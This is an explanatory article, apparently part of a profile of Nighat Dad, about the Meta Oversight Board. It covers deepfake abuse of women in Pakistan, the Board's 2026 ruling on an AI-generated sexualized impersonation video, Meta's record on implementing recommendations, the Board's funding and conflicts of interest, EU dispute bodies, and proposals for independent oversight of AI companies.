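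Dad told AFP that she opposed one government response, blocking whole platforms. Pakistani authorities had previously blocked YouTube and TikTok, and had kept X banned since the February 2024 elections. She called such blocks "a quick solution for the government" that violated freedom of expression and access to information. Her objection is compatible with supporting the removal of a particular fake, because a block also silences people who have done nothing wrong, including women who want to answer their abusers.

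In December 2025, Dad told Dawn that DRF's helpline was seeing a steady rise in deepfake pornography, doctored images, voice manipulation and AI impersonation (*From fake profiles to deepfake porn*, 2025). "With just a photo and a free app, anyone can manufacture a scandal", she said. She asked for stronger safeguards on platforms, faster removal of synthetic media and proper funding for helplines. The helpline recorded 3,171 new cases in 2024, but that total covers many kinds of online harassment and abuse, not only deepfakes.

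Dad said the AI cases mostly involved women in public life. Dawn also spoke to a marketing professional from Karachi, under the name Maria. Her former boyfriend doctored old photographs of the two of them hugging and sent them to her fiancé, and the engagement ended. Faster takedowns would not have helped her, because the man needed to reach only one person. Women whose images do spread publicly get little help from the law. Pakistan secured 92 convictions from 1,375 cybercrime cases in 2023.

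### The woman who had closed her account

In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-generated, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. She was not a public figure. Meta's systems flagged the post the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but no human reviewed it. Two users then reported it and one appealed, but there was still no review. The user who appealed told the Oversight Board that the video impersonated a friend, who had already closed her account.

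After the Board contacted Meta, its specialists reviewed the video and left it up for adults only. Meta said it had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she had not reported the video herself, and that a report from her would have been enough to remove it. Removal therefore depended on a complaint from someone who no longer used the platform, and Meta gave no weight to a friend's complaint on her behalf.

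In February 2026, the Digital Rights Foundation (DRF) submitted *Board to Address Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* (2026) as a public comment on the case. DRF argued that Meta should treat such videos as non-consensual sexual content even when they are only suggestive, rather than judging them by how much nudity they contain. It also argued that Meta should presume a private individual had not consented if there were credible signs of impersonation or AI manipulation. DRF opposed special rules for particular countries because it knew through its helpline of Pakistani women living in Italy and Britain who became victims of honour killings.

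DRF rejected age limits as a remedy because a woman's reputation suffers whether the viewers are over or under 18. One caller to its helpline reported that an actor's brother knew the pictures of her were fake, but said he would kill her if anyone else saw them. DRF asked Meta to:

- send these reports quickly to human reviewers and stop closing them automatically;
- suspend distribution of a reported video until someone has reviewed it;
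- use matching tools to block copies;
- create a separate way to report AI sexualized impersonation.

On 23 June 2026, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It found that AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default" and that an adults-only restriction does not stop the harm. It recommended that Meta count AI sexualized impersonation of a real person as a sign of non-consent, and add it as a separate category to reporting forms worldwide. At the time, Meta's specialised form was available only to residents of Texas and Florida. The Board also proposed letting users designate "connected accounts", such as those of friends or relatives, to report intimate images on their behalf.

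The decision and DRF's comment agree about consent, age limits and reporting. The Board's proposed signal was narrower in that it relied on clues such as captions and comments to show that a video impersonated a real person, but broader in that it also applied to public figures. The Board did not adopt DRF's requests to stop auto-closing these reports or to suspend videos during review. By then, US law required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery within 48 hours of notification. Meta had closed the report in the Indian case after the same period.

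The Board cited DRF's comment (PC-32481) several times, but the citations do not show that DRF caused the result. The Board had already recommended an AI signal in 2024. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* also argued that Meta had applied the wrong rule, and experts the Board consulted in March 2026 suggested a presumption of non-consent.

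Meta replied on 22 September 2026 in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), marking all three recommendations as "assessing feasibility". But it also said that the proposed signal was not operationally feasible, because people sometimes share AI images of themselves willingly. The Board had limited the signal to impersonation, which excludes such images, but reviewers would still have to distinguish impersonation from willing sharing. Meta also pointed to StopNCII.org, a service that lets adults create hashes of intimate images so that participating platforms can find copies. A woman can use it only once she has the image, so it cannot protect her from a fake she has not seen.

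Meta objected to connected accounts mainly because it could not verify at scale whether someone had permission to report for another person. This objection is weaker when a user has already chosen, in her account settings, who can report for her. But the woman in the video had closed her account, so some Board members wanted Meta to consider accepting reports from any account holder who recognises a person without an account. This would have covered the friend who reported the video, but it would also make false claims harder to detect.

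## How far the Board can hold Meta to account

When Dad announced in May 2020 that she was joining the Board, she wrote on Twitter that she believed in its "power, influence & independence", as Dawn reported in *Digital rights activist Nighat Dad part of Facebook's 'supreme court' for content* (2020). She was more guarded in an article for Dawn a few days later. She found it "understandable" that people doubted whether the Board could meaningfully change how Facebook moderates content. She pointed out that the Board would deal only with moderation, so others would still need to address monopoly power and discriminatory practices. She expected to need time to learn what worked, and thought it would take further effort to protect the Board's independence and keep it from "rubber stamping private power".

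In 2023 she told the AHA Foundation that transparency was the area where she had probably seen the most progress. She was proud that the Board had pushed Meta, which she called "a bit of a black box", to explain itself, and she thought the Board could achieve more.

Dad appears to have said little in public about the Board's limits since then. Her remarks from 2024 to 2026 mostly concern deepfakes, online abuse and government blocking. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), another founding member of the Board writes that Dad often says companies attentive to the periphery are the ones that thrive. This is advice to companies and does not assess the Board. The Board's confidentiality rules do not rule out such an assessment, since the same article criticises the Board's funding, membership and lack of power to enforce recommendations.

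### What "75% implemented" means

*From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's report on its first five years, says that Meta had implemented 75% of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. Engadget's April 2026 article *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* gives the same figure but says only that Meta had agreed to "at least some changes" in response to those recommendations. By that description, a recommendation counts even if Meta carried out only part of it.

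The Board's earlier figures also combined different outcomes. The Oversight Board's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) counted 191 recommendations up to early April 2023, and Meta had fully implemented, partly implemented or reported progress on about two-thirds of them. The later 75% therefore does not show that Meta fully carried out three-quarters of the Board's recommendations.

In the Board's favour, its data team tracks the recommendations with its own method and asks Meta for proof. Meta keeps a separate tally, and Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company had answered 326 recommendations by December 2025. The Board and Meta can disagree about the same recommendation, as they did over moving the ban on sexualized fakes.

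The Board could measure the effects of some of the changes. Meta had been removing posts with the Iranian protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to" or "down with" the country's supreme leader. After Meta agreed to allow it during the protests, Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. Meta also relaxed its treatment of "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other single word. The number of posts per day that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views then rose by 19.5%. News events could account for part of either increase, but both are consistent with Meta leaving up more political speech.

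Other recommendations are harder to count as successes. In June 2025 Meta confirmed that it had implemented a framework for evaluating its work on elections, as the Board had recommended two years earlier. The Board called this a positive step, but had not yet seen the framework in use and could not assess whether it worked. Meta never supplied the data the Board wanted on how accurately Meta enforces its rule against violence and incitement. In a case about a news documentary on child abuse in Pakistan, the Board asked Meta to list the exceptions to its rules in one place, and in the first half of 2025 Meta was still assessing whether it could.

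The record supports Dad's view of transparency better than it supports the 75% figure. Since 2024 Meta has told users which policy it thinks their post broke. It also tells them when it has removed a post at a government's request and, unless the law forbids it, which government asked. This is useful to people in countries where the state presses platforms to silence critics, a practice Dad has long campaigned against in Pakistan. The Board also exposed the workings of cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal, sometimes leaving harmful posts up for days or longer. Meta admitted to "a lack of governance" in the programme and later reported cutting the time needed to resolve most cross-check reviews by 96%.

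A percentage also gives every recommendation the same weight, so a clearer notice to users counts as much as a new rule on AI fakes. Bell reported that in September 2026 the Board still considered Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate".

### The January 2025 changes

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with community notes, which users write and rate. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and cut back automated enforcement against less serious violations. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that Meta had made the changes without the Board's input. The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, a network of more than 250 rights advocates, fact-checkers and others, called on the Board's members to resign together because Meta had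 "abandoned any pretense of oversight".

The Board's members stayed, and in April 2025 the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. Resigning would have drawn attention to Meta's conduct, but it would also have closed the only outside body that can order the company to restore or remove a post and require it to respond publicly to advice. The founding member who wrote in Just Security also stayed while denouncing Meta's retreat from moderation.

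Meta must obey the Board's ruling on a post, but it can change the rule behind that ruling without asking the Board. When Meta announced tests of community notes in 16 Latin American countries, the Board's co-chairs had no power to delay them but responded with a public statement, published on 10 September (Oversight Board, 2026).

*The Meta Oversight Board's First Term*, an academic study, describes the arrangement as self-regulation in which the Board has only as much power as Meta allows, and only for as long as Meta allows it. The study finds that the Board has brought about meaningful reforms and revealed decisions that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but has avoided the hardest questions put to it. In 2020, Dad based much of her case for the Board's independence on its binding decisions, which cover only individual posts.

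### A few hundred decisions, millions of appeals

The Board published just over 200 decisions in its first five years, according to *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, an article from the technology newsletter Platformer. The Board receives millions of requests, according to Engadget. Even if the total were only two million, the Board would have decided about one in 10,000. Platformer called the caseload "disappointingly few" and noted that a ruling can take most of a year.

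AI makes the mismatch worse. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, questioned the Board's capacity in *Meta's Oversight Board races to govern the AI surge*, Bhattacharya's article for the news site Rest of World. She said the "volume, velocity, and cross-language nature" of the problems had exploded because AI now produces much of the content and does much of the moderation. She thinks the Board needs either more members or better support, including more research, regional advisers and faster procedures for urgent cases. The Board has instead shrunk since 2023, although it also relies on staff in several countries, translators and briefings on local context.

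The Board picks cases that expose a wider fault, and was never meant to handle every user's complaint. One case can help many people who never appealed. After the case of the Colombian police cartoon, Meta set up a team and a warning system to find wrongly banked images whose removal many users were successfully appealing. Another recommendation led Meta to offer people a short lesson instead of a penalty for a first, less serious violation. Over three months from January 2025, nearly three million users began the lesson, and more than 80% of them finished it and avoided a strike.

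The Board achieved these gains through recommendations, so its influence depends on whether Meta adopts them. The gains also came too late for most of the people whose complaints revealed the fault. A woman in Lahore who reports a fake of herself needs an answer within hours, and the Board will almost certainly not take her case. In 2026 the Board began a pilot to review Meta's decisions on whole accounts, a frequent source of complaints. The pilot expands what the Board can review but also adds to the cases waiting for it.

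### Meta's money

Meta, then Facebook, committed $130 million to the Board's trust in 2019 and a further $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back committed money if it dislikes a ruling. In its five-year report, the Board said its operations were fully funded up to 2027.

That protection covers money already promised, and Meta alone decides whether to promise more. In 2026 Engadget reported that the Board's standing within Meta was in question. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* summarised the reasons as shifting priorities on content policy and "dwindling investment". In May Meta committed another $13 million. Carozza wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that this would secure operations through 2028, and that Meta would go on referring difficult cases and answering recommendations.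 The new money removed the immediate threat of closure, but it runs out before Dad's last possible term would end in 2029.

None of this proves that money has influenced a decision. The Board has often ruled against Meta, and the Just Security article argues that relying on a single funder has not compromised its independence. But members who know a renewal is coming may become more cautious about what they ask for, and outsiders would struggle to detect this. The article proposes a fund paid for by the whole industry. It also suggests that the Board present its annual report directly to Meta's directors, so that shareholders could see which recommendations the company had refused.

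Working for other companies would give the Board another source of money, and Dad hoped in 2020 that it might become a model for them. The Board needs Meta's approval to take on outside work, and by April 2026 Meta had declined to move the plan forward. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, reported in July that no other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board.

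### Dad's two roles

The Oversight Board discloses that Dad is also executive director of DRF. But each time DRF commented on a case, an organisation led by a Board member was trying to persuade the Board.

The Board's charter bars members from having actual or perceived conflicts of interest that could compromise their independent judgement. This implies that a member with a conflict in a particular case should step aside. Outsiders cannot check whether Dad did so in the 2024 cases, because neither decision mentions it. The Board may have dealt with the matter privately, so the omission is not evidence of misconduct.

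There are also good reasons for the overlap. The Board recruits people who know how online abuse works, and many of them will come from organisations that take positions on it. DRF made its arguments openly, under its own name, and any other group could answer them. The Board did not adopt all of DRF's arguments, and in 2026 it left out two of the group's requests.

The Board could add a short note to each decision stating that an organisation led by a member had commented and that the member took no part in the case, without naming the other panelists. This would settle most doubts. At present, readers have to trust a process the Board does not disclose, which is awkward because the Board's main success has been getting Meta to explain itself.

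### Dispute bodies under EU law

Users in the European Union can also take disputes with platforms to independent settlement bodies under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online platforms. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust.

| | Oversight Board | EU dispute bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates them | Meta, through a charter and a trust | Private organisations, which a national regulator must certify |
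| Who may appeal | Users of Meta's platforms worldwide, but the Board chooses which cases to hear | Users in the EU, including people who reported a post, on any platform the body covers |
| What binds | The decision on the post; recommendations do not bind | Nothing; the platform must engage in good faith but may reject the outcome |
| Time allowed | Up to 90 days to select a case, then about 90 to decide it | 90 days, or up to 180 for very complex disputes |

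The EU bodies suit someone who wants a ruling on her own complaint. Her case does not have to be one that could set a precedent, and the platform normally pays the fees. But Meta can ignore their rulings, while it must obey the Board's. The EU bodies also lack the Board's role of questioning Meta about its systems and proposing changes to its rules for everyone.

A woman's options for appeal depend on where she lives. A Pakistani woman in Italy could take a dispute over a fake image to an EU body, but a woman in Britain or Pakistan could not. For most of the people Dad had in mind in 2020, the Board is still the only way to appeal Meta's decisions outside the company without going to court.

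### The October 2026 letter to AI companies

On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board addressed an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), to companies building AI. Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), a Chinese news flash, reported three of the letter's conditions for an oversight body, which must have a diverse membership, not work in isolation, and be independent of the companies it oversees.

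Two Board members, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, had set out a fuller design that July in *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, published by Tech Policy Press. They wanted a body that makes binding decisions, has secure funding and controls its own membership. It would publish its decisions, how it reached them and how the company responded. They credited Anthropic with doing more than many of its competitors, and mentioned its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in governing the company.

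The Board meets these conditions only in part. Its decisions on posts bind Meta, and it has chosen its own new members since 2023, but Meta still funds it. Its method may also fit AI poorly. The Board reviews a post after someone complains, whereas a chatbot's answer may reach one person in private and leave nothing to restore or take down. The Just Security article argues that a body that only reacts to individual cases is too slow for AI, and that it needs the authority and resources to give guidance before harm spreads.

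The Board published the letter in its own name, and Dad does not appear to have signed it individually or commented on it. The letter's call for a diverse membership is close to the hopes she had in 2020 for the Global South. AI companies are free to ignore the letter, since even Meta is obliged to answer the Board only because it agreed to.
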